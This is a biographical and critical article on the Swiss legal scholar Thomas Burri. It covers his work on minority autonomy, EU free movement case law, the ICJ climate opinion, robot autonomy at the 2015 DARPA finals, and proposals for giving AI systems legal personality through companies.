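# Thomas Burri: career and work of a St. Gallen scholar of international and European law

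## Education, university posts and research on international and European law

Thomas Burri is a Swiss legal scholar and, since 1 August 2026, a full professor of international and European law at the University of St. Gallen (HSG). He writes about international courts and European Union law, and since 2012 has also written about robots and artificial intelligence. His more visible projects include a competition that tested the EU's AI legislation in practice and a count of what states told the International Court of Justice about climate change.

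International law consists mainly of the rules that states make for one another, by treaty or through long practice. The International Court of Justice in The Hague decides disputes between states. It also issues advisory opinions, which clarify specific questions of law for the body that requests them, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs in *What is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice?* These opinions are not formally binding, but governments and courts take them seriously. EU law has a stronger effect within countries because national judges must apply it even when it conflicts with their own country's statutes. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has final authority over its interpretation.

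### From Basel to a chair in St. Gallen

Burri studied law at the University of Basel from 1996 to 2002 and spent part of his studies in Paris. In 2008 he took an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, at the College of Europe in Bruges, and in 2009 he completed a doctorate at the University of Zurich with the highest distinction. He is also a member of the Zurich bar, though the author's note to his *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the admission without a year.

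Little is recorded about Burri's time between Basel and St. Gallen, and the university names no post that he held between 2002 and 2011. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, he thanks the University of Zurich for research funding, a Zurich law firm for the scholarship to Bruges, and friends and colleagues in Bolzano, Budapest, Paris and Regensburg, but he mentions no employer. European Sources Online lists an article he published in 2008 on national minorities in European and world trade law, which combined the subjects of his two later theses.

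The University of St. Gallen hired Burri in 2011 as an assistant professor, the most junior of three professorial ranks and usually a fixed-term post. Associate professors normally have permanent posts, and full professors hold the highest rank. In Switzerland and Germany, scholars traditionally complete a habilitation before moving beyond assistant professor. This is a qualification after the doctorate, usually a second major thesis. Burri completed his in 2015 and received with it the licence to teach international, European and constitutional law. He became an associate professor on 1 February 2021, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Appointment* (2021), and a full professor five and a half years later.

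In 2017 and 2018 he stood in for the holders of the international law chairs at the Technical University of Dresden and the Humboldt University of Berlin. He has also been a guest researcher at Harvard Law School and in Munich, Brisbane and San Diego. He ran the master's programme in international law at the University of St. Gallen until 2026, having started in 2016 according to the university's 2021 notice, or in 2015 according to its *Appointment* (2026). In 2023 he and five colleagues founded the law school's Law & Tech Lab. He is now setting up a centre for international legal practice and plans to work more closely with the practice of dispute settlement, including arbitration.

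### Two minorities and the idea of a model

In *Models of Autonomy?*, the published version of his doctoral thesis, Burri (2010) examined whether a government that wants to let a minority run some of its own affairs can copy an arrangement that worked elsewhere. He studied the German minority in Hungary and the islands of French Polynesia.

Earlier scholars had looked for general principles of successful autonomy. Burri distrusted this approach because a universal model ignores local circumstances and easily becomes an export of Western policy. He proposed a smaller unit, the "model trait", which pairs one problem that a minority faces with the legal device that solved it. The device is a model only for that problem, and only if it has a record of success.

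The Hungarian Germans, about 120,000 people in the 2001 census, live scattered across the country, so parliament attached their autonomy to persons rather than to a territory. The minority has self-governments at three levels, with powers over schooling and culture. Burri credited this arrangement with slowing "runaway integration", his term for the gradual absorption of a minority into the majority's language and culture. He also liked Hungary's voting rule, under which anyone can take part by declaring that they belong to the minority. Nobody checks the declaration, and officials keep it secret and destroy it after the election. This suited a country where many people had feared ethnic registers since the Second World War, and it led to fewer abuses than the earlier system, which required no declaration.

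The same law covered the Roma but did little for them, because their problem was a lack of integration, which the legal device could not fix. This is the closest the thesis comes to a controlled comparison, with one state and one legal device but two different problems. It supports Burri's central claim that lawmakers should design autonomy around a particular minority's difficulties. He admitted that the claim might look painfully obvious, but Hungary and France had both ignored it.

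Burri studied French Polynesia's territorial autonomy within France, a state that insists on its own unity. His broad lesson was to proceed in stages, which gives politicians in Paris, worried that Corsica and others would ask for the same, time to get used to each step. His narrower lesson concerned land, which is scarce on the islands and has a colonial history. Under a 2004 statute, the local authorities may take the buyer's place when someone transfers land to a person who has not lived there long enough.

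The land rule fits Burri's own test badly. A model trait needs a record of success, and he conceded that the authorities had arguably never applied the rule, though he argued that a power held in reserve can sometimes be enough. That may be true, but reassuring people is a weaker achievement than keeping land in local hands.

Burri acknowledged the limits of his method. Lawyers, unlike most natural scientists, cannot run experiments, so they observe existing arrangements and judge what caused what. He deliberately chose arrangements that had been stable for some time, which left him few outright failures for comparison. He also did not test any of his four traits in a third place, although he thought the Romansh speakers of the Swiss canton of Graubünden might benefit from the Hungarian system. Two case studies can explain how a device works in its current setting and why a poorly targeted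 one fails, but whether it would work elsewhere remains an informed guess. Burri illustrated this with a hydrofoil ferry he took from Bora-Bora in 1996. It was fast and modern but unfit for the open Pacific, and it had to seek shelter after the waves broke some of its windows.

### The formulas of the EU's highest court

For his habilitation, Burri studied free movement law, the EU rules that let goods, people, services, companies and capital cross borders between member states. Garben (2021) traces the usual list of four freedoms (goods, persons, services and capital) to the treaty article that defines the internal market. Free movement law also includes the freedom of establishment, which lets people and companies from one member state set up business in another.

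The treaty articles are short, so much depends on how the judges interpret them. In *Hoekstra* (1964), the Court had to decide who counts as a "worker" for social security purposes. It gave the word a single European meaning, so member states could not define it themselves, and it included people who had been employed, could be employed again and had kept up their insurance voluntarily. The phrase "the greatest possible freedom" comes from that judgment, and the Court was still using it in 2013.

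Burri (2015), in *The Greatest Possible Freedom*, asked when the Court uses such phrases and how strongly they influence its decisions. He collected all of the roughly 1,400 decisions on the free movement of persons and services up to 16 April 2013. The official database could not store notes or flag cases, so he went through the printed court reports from cover to cover, which took almost three years. He left out goods and capital and covered companies only in part.

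Burri then traced three families of formulas through this material. The Court uses the first to read a freedom broadly or an exception narrowly, and the second to say that EU law merely coordinates national social security systems and does not harmonise them. The third concerns citizenship of the Union, which the Court calls a "fundamental status". Burri calls the force of a formula "spin". A reader who sees the formula in a judgment expects the case to go a certain way, and the case does go that way and ends there.

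Burri showed that four leading works on the Court's methods supported their remarks about broad and narrow interpretation with one case, two cases, seven cases and an unspecified number. He instead used the whole body of decisions, which allowed him to establish where a formula first appeared, in which fields the Court used it and when its use declined.

Spin is much harder to establish. If the expected result follows a formula, the formula may have led the judges to it, or they may have settled on the result first and picked a phrase to justify it. Gunnar Beck, one of the four authors, had argued in 2012 that a mixture of factors decides such cases, including motives outside the law. Burri thought it too simple to treat a court's reasons as justification after the fact, and he insisted that a court speaking to several hundred million people does not choose its words by accident. That is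 reasonable, but it does not answer Beck, since judges can also choose a pretext with care. Burri accepted that a study of texts cannot fully explain why a formula appears, because it does not capture the composition of the bench or who drafts the judgment. For citizenship, he added a useful check by examining judgments without the formula. Yet in the book's abstract he writes of the formulas' "almost eerie power", a much bolder claim than his method allows.

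### Chagos and the climate case

Burri's work on the International Court of Justice began with the dispute over the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. The United Kingdom separated the islands from Mauritius, then still its colony, in 1965. It later removed the inhabitants, and the United States built a military base on the island of Diego Garcia. The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. Burri contributed to an analysis published in 2018, before the Court had answered, which is listed on the University of St. Gallen's *Thomas Burri* page. On 25 February 2019 the Court held that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation and must end its administration of the islands. Two years later Burri and Jamie Trinidad, a Cambridge law fellow and practising barrister, published an edited volume on the opinion, *The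 International Court of Justice and Decolonisation*. According to the University of St. Gallen, Burri also supported "certain islanders" in the decolonisation of the archipelago, though the university does not specify which islanders or what he did for them.

Burri took a quite different, quantitative approach to the climate proceedings. The General Assembly had asked the Court in March 2023 what international law requires of states in protecting the climate. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, arises when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. That belief is usually hard to document, so the case also appealed to lawyers because 91 states and organisations had put theirs in writing.

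Switzerland gave Burri confidential early access to the briefs to support its own submission. With two student assistants he coded the participants' answers to 33 legal questions. Burri (2024), in *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, published the first results during the hearings, when about 60 percent of the briefs were public. They covered 52 submissions:

| Question | Yes | No | No clear answer |
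|---|---|---|---|
| Should the opinion reach beyond the climate treaties? | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| Does the duty to prevent cross-border harm cover greenhouse gases? | 36 | 9 | 7 |
| Do human rights duties extend beyond a state's own territory? | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Do the general rules on state responsibility apply? | 38 | 9 | 5 |

Days later, the University of St. Gallen's *Climate change in court* (2024) gave updated figures. The share of yes answers had risen by seven percentage points on the duty to prevent harm and by no more than two on the other questions. The final version, Burri's *Data from Submissions of Participants to the International Court of Justice* (2025), also covers the oral hearings and draws on more than 10,000 pages. Burri was working with one of the participants whose arguments he counted, so it matters that he made the data public and others can check the coding.

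The Court delivered its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It took a broad view of its task, applied the duty to prevent harm to the climate, and held that the ordinary rules of state responsibility govern violations. In *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change*, Burri (2025) found that about 80 percent of the 111 participants shared the Court's position on each of these points and about 12 percent opposed it. He noted that the opposing states have roughly half the world's population. He concluded that the Court had taken a "majoritarian approach" to making and interpreting international law.

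The judges may have agreed with the majority without being influenced by it, since both may have read the same precedents in the same way. Burri has better evidence in the ruling's wording, where the judges themselves invoked what "most participants" had argued. The human right to a clean and healthy environment is a harder case for him. The Court recognised the right, yet only 47 percent of participants had called it binding, while 24 percent said it was not and 29 percent gave no clear answer. Just 30 states supported the right both in their national law and before the Court. Burri took this to mean that the judges had gone further than the states. But about two in three of the participants who took a position called the right binding, so his conclusion depends a good deal on how one interprets the lack of a clear answer from the rest.

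Burri has since announced a more general project called "phenomenal international law". The university said in August 2026 that a book of that title would appear in the autumn and that three draft chapters were already online. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the book has come out. In *Phenomenal International Law, Part 1: Chasing Chagos*, Burri (2025) presents the approach as a response to two pressures on his field: major powers, including the United States and Russia, are turning from law to force, and AI now drafts briefs, summarises long judgments and writes manuals of international law in a fraction of the time international lawyers used to need.

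## First work on robots and the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

In his profile on the University of St. Gallen's *Law & Tech Lab* page, Burri dates the start of his research on robots and AI to 2012 but does not say why he began it. His main project in those years, his habilitation, has no obvious connection with robots.

In autumn 2014, Burri and Isabelle Wildhaber, a St. Gallen professor of private and business law, invited papers for a conference on machines that make decisions by themselves. Three weeks before the conference, Burri attended the DARPA Robotics Challenge in California, where he watched some of the most advanced of these machines try to open a door.

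### Two days at the finals

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Robotics Challenge in 2012, a year after an earthquake and tsunami led to severe damage at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The agency wanted robots that could do the first emergency work in such places. At the finals in Pomona, near Los Angeles, on 5 and 6 June 2015, 23 teams competed on a course of eight tasks, which included turning a valve and climbing steps. The organizers deliberately kept the connection between the robots and their operators poor.

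A South Korean team won the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, but many of the robots fell over. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, described how a doorknob could stop some of the world's most advanced rescue robots. The news site Robohub (2015) chose as its quote of the contest roboticist Rodney Brooks's joke that anyone afraid of a robot apocalypse should keep their doors closed.

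Burri attended the challenge and took notes, which became the core of his article *The Politics of Robot Autonomy*, published in 2017 in a journal issue dated 2016. On the first afternoon he spoke to members of four teams. The next day he visited the exhibition next to the course and talked to people at about ten stands. Their firms and laboratories built drones, underwater vehicles, household robots and a robotic fish. His footnotes give the place and time of nearly every conversation.

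This was new for Burri, who had just spent years working with printed court reports, and it was also unusual in his field. He quotes the robot law specialists Neil Richards and William Smart, who observed that few people have seen an actual robot, so most judge robots by how others depict them.

### What engineers mean by autonomy

Burri mainly argues that people who debate robot autonomy often mean different things by the word. On the technical view, autonomy is whatever programmers can achieve with code today. The philosophical view concerns what robots may become. Burri also calls these the operators' view and the observers' view, but he does not sort people by profession. He mentions a retired lieutenant colonel who helped found the campaign against "killer robots", and a *New York Times* journalist who leans towards the engineers.

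The technical view is easiest to follow in the "supervised autonomy" that several teams used in Pomona. A person sets the goal and the robot's software works out how to reach it. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made its humanoid robot, Atlas, walk in roughly this way:

1. The robot scans the ground with a laser, and the software marks the obstacles.
2. The software calculates patches of ground where a foot can land safely.
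3. It chooses a sequence of footsteps across these patches. This is a mixed-integer optimisation, a problem that combines either-or choices (which patch) with continuous ones (where on the patch).
4. It calculates how the pressure under the feet has to shift during the walk, and passes the result to the program that controls the robot's movements.

The operator therefore decides where Atlas goes but not where it puts each foot. Richards and Smart, writing about robots in general, observed that such operators have good control over what a robot does but only loose control over how it does it.

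The teams differed considerably in how much autonomy they gave their robots. Carnegie Mellon University's team had added autonomy to its robot, CHIMP, to make it faster and less dependent on the connection. A member of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's team told Burri that its robot, RoboSimian, perhaps had less autonomy than some others because the team had built it mainly to cross rubble safely, which the finals hardly required in the end. The University of Bonn's team gave its robot "very little autonomy" because the competition barely rewarded autonomy. The Bonn robot led after the first day, having completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes, and finished fourth.

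These answers are the best evidence in the article. The teams all treated autonomy as a design choice rather than a threshold that a machine crosses, and they added more or less of it depending on the connection, the scoring and the time they had. Customers apparently thought the same way. At the stand of iRobot, which makes household and military robots, Burri heard that the armed forces want no autonomy at all near a bomb that needs disarming.

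The method has clear limits. Burri had about fifteen conversations, most of them probably short, with whoever was at the stand. He does not report asking everyone the same questions. Exhibitors at a trade show also have products to sell, which gives them reason to sound reassuring. One roboticist asked not to be named, and Burri's accounts of the conversations remain in his files, so nobody else can check them. He did put some of his video clips online, with an apology for their quality.

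Other researchers studied the same finals more systematically. For *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), evaluators sat in the control rooms of 20 of the 23 teams and watched the operators. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the teams on how much autonomy they had used and why errors had occurred. These papers are the place to start for readers who want to know how the robots worked.

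Burri's notes are better evidence of how engineers talk about their machines, which is what he needs for his argument. The blog post *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*, another eyewitness account, agrees with the engineers he met on the basic facts. It describes heavy use of remote control and concludes that robots were nowhere near doing such tasks alone.

The technical view goes out of date quickly because the code keeps changing. MIT's team planned Atlas's steps with a model of that particular robot, but in May 2026 Robohub reported a framework for teaching one skill to robots of different designs without rewriting the code for each.

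### Why observers see more

Burri looked for the causes of the philosophical view rather than dismissing it as a layman's mistake. One cause is that most of the robots in Pomona looked at least somewhat human. He could tell from the spectators' faces, and from the crowd's reaction when a robot fell, that they saw something like a person in trouble. His clips counter this impression. In one, the robot Running Man takes several minutes to walk a few steps over the rubble. For another, Burri advises viewers to notice how nimbly the spectators in the foreground are walking.

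Companies encourage the confusion when it benefits them. In 2014 the German manufacturer Kuka published a video of one of its robots narrowly losing at table tennis to the professional player Timo Boll, but it later emerged that the game had never taken place.

Burri also blamed a habit of treating robotics and artificial intelligence as one subject. Software was progressing quickly, and a DeepMind program had just learned to play Go at a high level. But a robot has to work in the physical world, where things happen that no simulation has predicted. He added that success in one task did not carry over to others, and that a self-driving car was far from being able to cook a meal. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. It is now much less accurate for software, since a single model can handle a very wide range of tasks, but it remains somewhat more accurate for robots with arms and legs.

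Burri argued that neither view is truer. He took his method from the American law professor Jack Balkin, who had adapted deconstruction for lawyers. It starts from a pair of opposed ideas, one of which usually passes for the real or basic one, and shows that this ranking is not inevitable. Burri applied it to the engineers' view, which lawyers who have just encountered a robot will be tempted to rank first. He argued that each view has its own justification and that practical circumstances drive both. An engineer has to know what a prototype will do this afternoon, while a diplomat drafting a weapons treaty has to think about machines that nobody has built.

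This is persuasive as long as the two views answer different questions. It is less helpful when they disagree about a fact, such as how soon a certain kind of machine will exist, because one side can then be wrong.

### The same word in Geneva

Burri's other example was the debate in Geneva about lethal autonomous weapons, for which he cited reports and campaign papers. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had argued against such weapons in *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend the development and use of these weapons until they had agreed on rules. From 2014, states discussed them at informal expert meetings under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons.

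The campaigners acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. They wanted a ban in advance, like the earlier one on blinding lasers, so they had to argue from what robots would become. In 2015 Human Rights Watch described the weapons as "years, not decades, away". The campaigners used the philosophical view for a political purpose, but they were also making a forecast that events can confirm or refute. Burri's even-handed treatment does not help a diplomat judge how much to trust that forecast.

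The campaigners' other model was the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Burri was sceptical of this model and cited two scholars of the treaty who had found no single lesson in it for other issues. He also noted that the same scholars summed up the case against mines by describing them as machines that lie in wait for their victims, beyond the control of any soldier. He thought observers would probably say exactly the same about autonomous robots.

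The participants had not settled what "autonomous" meant, either. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had warned in 2010 that it could mean a capacity for moral reasoning or merely the ability to act without human control, a sense that might include a thermometer. Many hoped to avoid the problem by demanding "meaningful human control", which meant that people should keep real, not merely formal, control over what an autonomous system does. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called the idea immensely popular but found no consensus on what it required. Burri agreed that there was no consensus, but added that Crootof's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on the word "independently", was open to a similar objection.

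Burri seems right to have thought that control and autonomy were similar notions. Anyone who fixes how much control a person must keep also fixes how much autonomy the machine may have, so negotiating about control instead of autonomy raises the same question again. In Pomona, MIT's operator had full control over the robot's destination but hardly any over its footsteps, which is harmless when a robot is walking to a valve. For a weapon, the negotiators would have to specify which decisions could be left to the machine.

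Burri's account explains why the two camps talked past each other but offers no way to reconcile them. He later returned to the subject with the ethicist Markus Christen in an expert report, *Rechtliche und ethische Dimensionen der Robotik im Sicherheitsbereich*, which described the state of humanitarian law on autonomous weapons as a stalemate. Five years after Burri's article, Chesterman still found in *Autonomy* (2021) that writers on regulation paid "surprisingly little attention" to what "autonomy" meant. Chesterman sorted the issues by the problems they pose for regulators, such as managing the risks of a new technology, which is probably more useful for drafting rules than Burri's division by outlook.

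### A conference and its consequences

The St. Gallen conference, "The Man and the Machine: When Systems Take Decisions Autonomously", took place on 26 and 27 June 2015. The organisers had invited papers from any discipline and received them from around the world. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson spoke about teaching machines to behave ethically, Kate Darling about the effects of describing robots in human terms, and Salil Mehra about competition law when algorithms set prices.

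A special issue followed with five articles, including one by Burri. Burri and Wildhaber (2017) explained in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Man and the Machine* that they did not insist on mixing the disciplines in print, because authors often have to write for their own field. The issue was therefore more purely legal than the conference had been.

Its opening article, by the American law professor Shawn Bayern, mattered most for Burri's later work. It discussed what modern company law means for the regulation of autonomous systems. By November 2016, Bayern, Burri and four others had written a paper together. Burri's *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* (2016) summarised their claim that existing company law can give such systems legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

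### Five theses on machine learning

One of the four others was Thomas D. Grant, who also helped to organise a symposium on machine learning and the law in Barcelona on 8 December 2016. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Burri and his university both say that he had a paper at the conference that year. He very probably presented it at the symposium rather than in the main programme, because his set of five theses, *Machine Learning and the Law* (Burri, 2017), has the same title as the symposium. This is an inference, since the official listing, *Machine Learning and the Law* by Weller, Grant and colleagues, lists no papers.

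The call for papers (NIPS, 2016) invited submissions of up to six pages, welcomed "careful thought pieces" and promised a decision within about two weeks. That format suits a lawyer defending five theses, but acceptance is not equivalent to a technical result passing the main conference's review, and this affects how far readers can rely on the paper.

The theses concern systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For Burri, the central difficulty is that their behaviour is "not fully foreseeable in all situations". *Reasonable Skill and Care in the Age of Machine Learning*, from the technology law society SCL, cites this passage as a succinct statement of the basic problem of liability. In many legal systems, a person is liable for carelessness only if a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, so if nobody could foresee what a learning system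 would do, the victim may have no one to sue.

But courts rarely require that a harm was foreseeable in every detail. A dog owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite but usually has to pay for the injury, either because the general danger was obvious or because the law makes owners liable without fault. A company that sells a learning system can likewise know that the system will sometimes go wrong without knowing how. Burri's observation is therefore strongest for kinds of harm that no one had reason to expect, and much weaker for the ordinary errors of a system whose maker has measured its error rate.

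## Legal arguments about AI, companies and the EU internal market

In his theses on machine learning, Burri left open whom a victim could sue when a system does something nobody foresaw. His best-known argument about AI concerns a system that people could sue directly because it would have its own company. Shawn Bayern, who opened the St. Gallen special issue, supplied the method for putting software in charge of a company. Burri, who had written his habilitation on free movement case law, worked out what would happen if such a company did business across the EU.

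### A company without members

Bayern had been publishing on the method since 2014. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, examined whether the method would work under US, German, Swiss and British law. The six authors state that they contributed equally.

One of their two main examples is a cloud-storage service that runs without staff. Customers pay online, perhaps in cryptocurrency. The software uses the money to rent space from providers such as Amazon and retrieves customers' files automatically. The contracts include only obligations that the software can fulfil. None of this requires advanced AI, and the method works however intelligent the software is.

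Such a service would normally belong to somebody. To make it independent, its founder could use a limited liability company (LLC), a very flexible US business form. The owners of an LLC are its members, and its internal rules, the operating agreement, can contain almost anything. There are five steps:

1. The founder sets up an LLC as its only member and files the papers with a US state.
2. The founder enters into an operating agreement, possibly with the LLC itself as the other party.
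3. The agreement lays down that the LLC will do whatever the storage software determines, subject to any conditions the founder wants.
4. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment that the software runs on.
5. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The third step rests on what Bayern calls the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", under which an operating agreement can adopt the state of any physical system, including a running program, as the company's acts. The storage service could then own its income, sue Amazon over an outage and be sued over lost files.

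The fifth step is the least secure, because many state laws do not provide for an LLC without members. New York's statute refers to a period of 180 days without members but lets the operating agreement set a different one. Such rules are meant to give heirs or creditors time to settle matters after an owner has gone. The authors admit that they are using transitional rules permanently and ask whether the law should allow it.

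### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The German counterpart of the LLC is the GmbH. It must have a member when it is founded, but it can later lose its only owner, for instance by acquiring or inheriting its own shares. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", can survive. Some consider it impossible and a few think it can last indefinitely, but the prevailing opinion is that it exists only until its dissolution.

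The main objection is that a company without members has no one to take decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could take them. That would help the storage service little, because German law separately requires the directors to be human. Bayern and colleagues themselves write in their conclusion that a human member would have to "chaperone" the system.

In Switzerland, a stock corporation cannot own all of its own shares, because it may not vote them and nobody else could vote at the annual meeting. It also needs a human director, whom the courts might hold liable for the software's decisions as if they were the director's own. A Swiss foundation looks more promising because it is a fund dedicated to a purpose and never has members. The storage service would probably qualify, since it benefits its users, but software that ran only for its own sake might not. The foundation would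 still need at least three human trustees, and a public authority would supervise it permanently.

British law requires every company to have at least one human director. But a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs no directors, and its members can be companies. Two companies could therefore form an LLP and agree to treat the acts of AI software as the LLP's own. If the companies are British, each must have a human director, so people would still be involved one level up.

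Bayern and colleagues also consider a bolder version, in which both members leave the LLP at once. A member who lets an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but here no member would remain. The storage service might then carry on until a creditor asked a court to wind up the LLP, or until the registrar struck it off for failing to file accounts, which only members can sign. They think this arrangement is unlikely to be stable and that keeping two members would work better.

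### Rights without people

Companies can generally claim some constitutional rights. The authors therefore ask what a court should do if a government seizes the storage company's property, refuses it a licence or forbids it to express a view. They offer three readings of the law:

- On a formalist reading, the company has the same rights as any other, because it is a legal person and it does not matter who is behind it.
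- On a less formalist reading, companies have rights only because people act through them, so a company without people has none.
- On a pragmatic reading, it depends on the right. The storage company could defend its property but could not, for example, invoke free speech to influence an election.

The paper does not choose between these readings, but its notes on the case law favour the pragmatic one, because courts have mostly decided separately for each right whether companies can claim it.

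They also foresaw a practical difficulty if Amazon changed its terms. No member would be left to amend the operating agreement, and the service would have to hire a programmer. That programmer might become the only person with real influence over the company, but company law has few rules about programmers.

Bayern and colleagues do not recommend any of this. "We do not aim here to be normative," they write, and they address both readers who are alarmed by the idea and readers who like it. Burri repeated the disclaimer in his summary of the paper. He does not say there, or in his summary of his later chapter on free movement, whether he thinks AI should have legal personality.

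One of the six, Thomas Grant, did take a position. He, Joanna Bryson and Mihailis Diamantis recommended against extending legal personality to robots. They saw no moral obligation to recognise AI as a legal person, and they judged the drawbacks too great and the moral gains too few. The storage service illustrates one possible drawback. If it loses a hospital's records and has no money, the hospital can win in court and still get nothing, and by then the founder has long since withdrawn.

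The joint paper deals with what the law permits and the other article with what it ought to permit, so Grant did not contradict himself. But the joint paper's subtitle describes it as a "blueprint" for entrepreneurs as well as regulators, and giving people instructions for building something encourages them, at least slightly, to build it.

### Free movement of algorithms

The joint paper ended with the question of whether one country would accept such an unusual company from another. Burri (2018) answered it for the EU in *Free Movement of Algorithms*, starting from the premise that a member state's law gives legal personality to a company run by AI. Suppose the storage service had gained legal personality in Germany this way and wanted to do business in France.

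Burri next argued that freedom of establishment would require France to recognise the company, relying on three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Daily Mail* (1988), a British newspaper group wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands for tax reasons while remaining a British company. The Court held that EU law gave it no right to do so, because companies exist only through the national law that creates them.

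In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement by registering a company in Britain, where it never traded. The Court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch. In *Überseering* (2002), German courts would not let a Dutch company sue over building work because they considered it had moved its headquarters to Germany. The Court held that Germany had to respect the legal capacity the company had under Dutch law.

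Together, the judgments let each member state decide how companies are created but largely oblige the others to accept companies created there. *Centros* would be especially useful to the storage service because its founder could set it up in the most permissive member state and trade in all the others.

In the last premise, on exceptions, Burri argued that states may take measures against an AI company only if no human being controls it, since there might then be nobody to punish for a crime. Even then, the measure must be proportionate. France could require the storage service to name a responsible person on its letterhead or in a register, and could prosecute that person if the service committed an offence. France could not refuse to recognise the company, because refusal would not help to enforce the law and would go further than necessary.

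The word "only" seems too strong. In *Überseering*, the Court accepted that states may sometimes restrict foreign companies to protect creditors, employees or the tax authorities, though not by denying their legal capacity. France might therefore be able to require the storage service to insure itself against losing files even if a human controlled it.

It is also unclear what would count as control. A programmer who rewrites the service's code arguably controls it, but programmers have no formal role in a company, a concern raised in the joint paper. If the programmer's influence counts as control, the exception does not apply, and France could not demand a responsible person under Burri's rule, even though it would want one in such a case.

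### The search for a European host

Burri's argument depends on finding a member state whose law allows such a company. Freedom of establishment covers companies formed under the law of a member state that have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the Union. A US LLC suits the five-step method best, but it does not qualify, even if it does business in the EU, and neither does a Swiss foundation. The British LLP qualified when Burri was writing, but the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. That leaves the GmbH, but most German lawyers think it has to dissolve once it has no members, and it needs a human director in any case.

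A memberless US LLC might operate indirectly, by owning a GmbH that ran the storage service and benefited from free movement like any other. German companies routinely own all the shares in their subsidiaries, so Bayern and colleagues appear to be mistaken when they write that the member of a GmbH must be a human being. The GmbH would still have a human director with the usual duties and liabilities. If that director really controlled it, Burri's rule would prevent other states from taking special measures against it, and they would have little reason to want any.

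Other member states may have more flexible business forms, and the joint paper encouraged lawyers to look for them. Until someone finds one, Burri has established only what EU law would probably require if a member state allowed AI companies. This is still a useful warning, because one permissive state could be enough to let such companies move freely within the EU.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament considered a more direct approach. In a 2017 resolution, which began as a draft report of May 2016, it asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots. As "electronic persons", they would be responsible for making good the damage they caused.

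Burri thought the EU was unlikely to create a new kind of legal person. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and he believed they gave it no power to do this. He also doubted that the necessary consensus would emerge. Company law avoided both problems, since a single member state could act alone and the others would have to accept the result.

More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics soon opposed the proposal in a letter to the Commission, calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's perception of robots. In October 2020 the Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI, a decision that Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) considered wrong. Pizzetti (2025) observed in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU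 now treats even the most advanced AI systems as mere products with different levels of risk.

Burri was therefore right about the outcome. His legal reason remains untested, because the Parliament changed its position before anyone had to decide whether the EU had the power. Since a company that follows software's instructions is still legally a company, treating AI as a product does not rule out the company route.

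### Five arguments about international law

Legal personality is also one of the subjects of *International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burri made five arguments:

- **Automation:** international law will not be automated.
- **Personhood:** lawyers must review the law as AI entities with legal personality emerge.
- **Weapons:** the Geneva talks will lead to a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on those that operate beyond meaningful human control.
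- **Control:** existing international law can help to clarify what control over AI means and how far people may delegate decisions.
- **Standardisation:** "supersoft law" will govern AI.

The argument about control is promising because international lawyers have long dealt with questions of control, such as when a state controls an armed group abroad closely enough to be responsible for the group's actions.

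The forecast about weapons was the boldest, and it did not come true quickly. In a 2022 chapter, Burri himself wrote that seven years of talks in Geneva had produced few concrete results "other than a great deal of publicity". States had agreed on eleven general principles but not on a ban.

Soft law consists of guidelines and declarations that are not legally binding. Burri seems to have used "supersoft" law to mean norms with even less formal authority, such as the technical standards of professional bodies. In April 2021, however, the Commission proposed a binding regulation, the EU AI Act.

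### How ethics entered the AI Act

The 2022 chapter offers a way to reconcile the forecast about supersoft law with the Commission's draft. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that engineers' associations, companies and campaign groups had written ethical principles for AI, and that these principles were now passing into domestic law without the help of a treaty. He called this "norm diffusion". As evidence, he compared the duties that the draft imposed on providers of high-risk AI with the earlier principles:

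| Duty in the 2021 draft | Counterpart in earlier ethical principles |
|---|---|
| Use suitable data and examine it for bias | Warnings against bias, but seldom detailed rules on data |
| Enable users to interpret the system's output | Calls for transparency or explanations |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Calls for safety and the prevention of misuse |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | No call for a comprehensive system of this kind |

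These similarities do not prove that the principles influenced the draft. Bias and opacity are well-known problems of machine learning, and the Commission's officials could have learned about them from other sources. The draft's basic design, which makes duties depend on risk, was also largely absent from the ethics documents.

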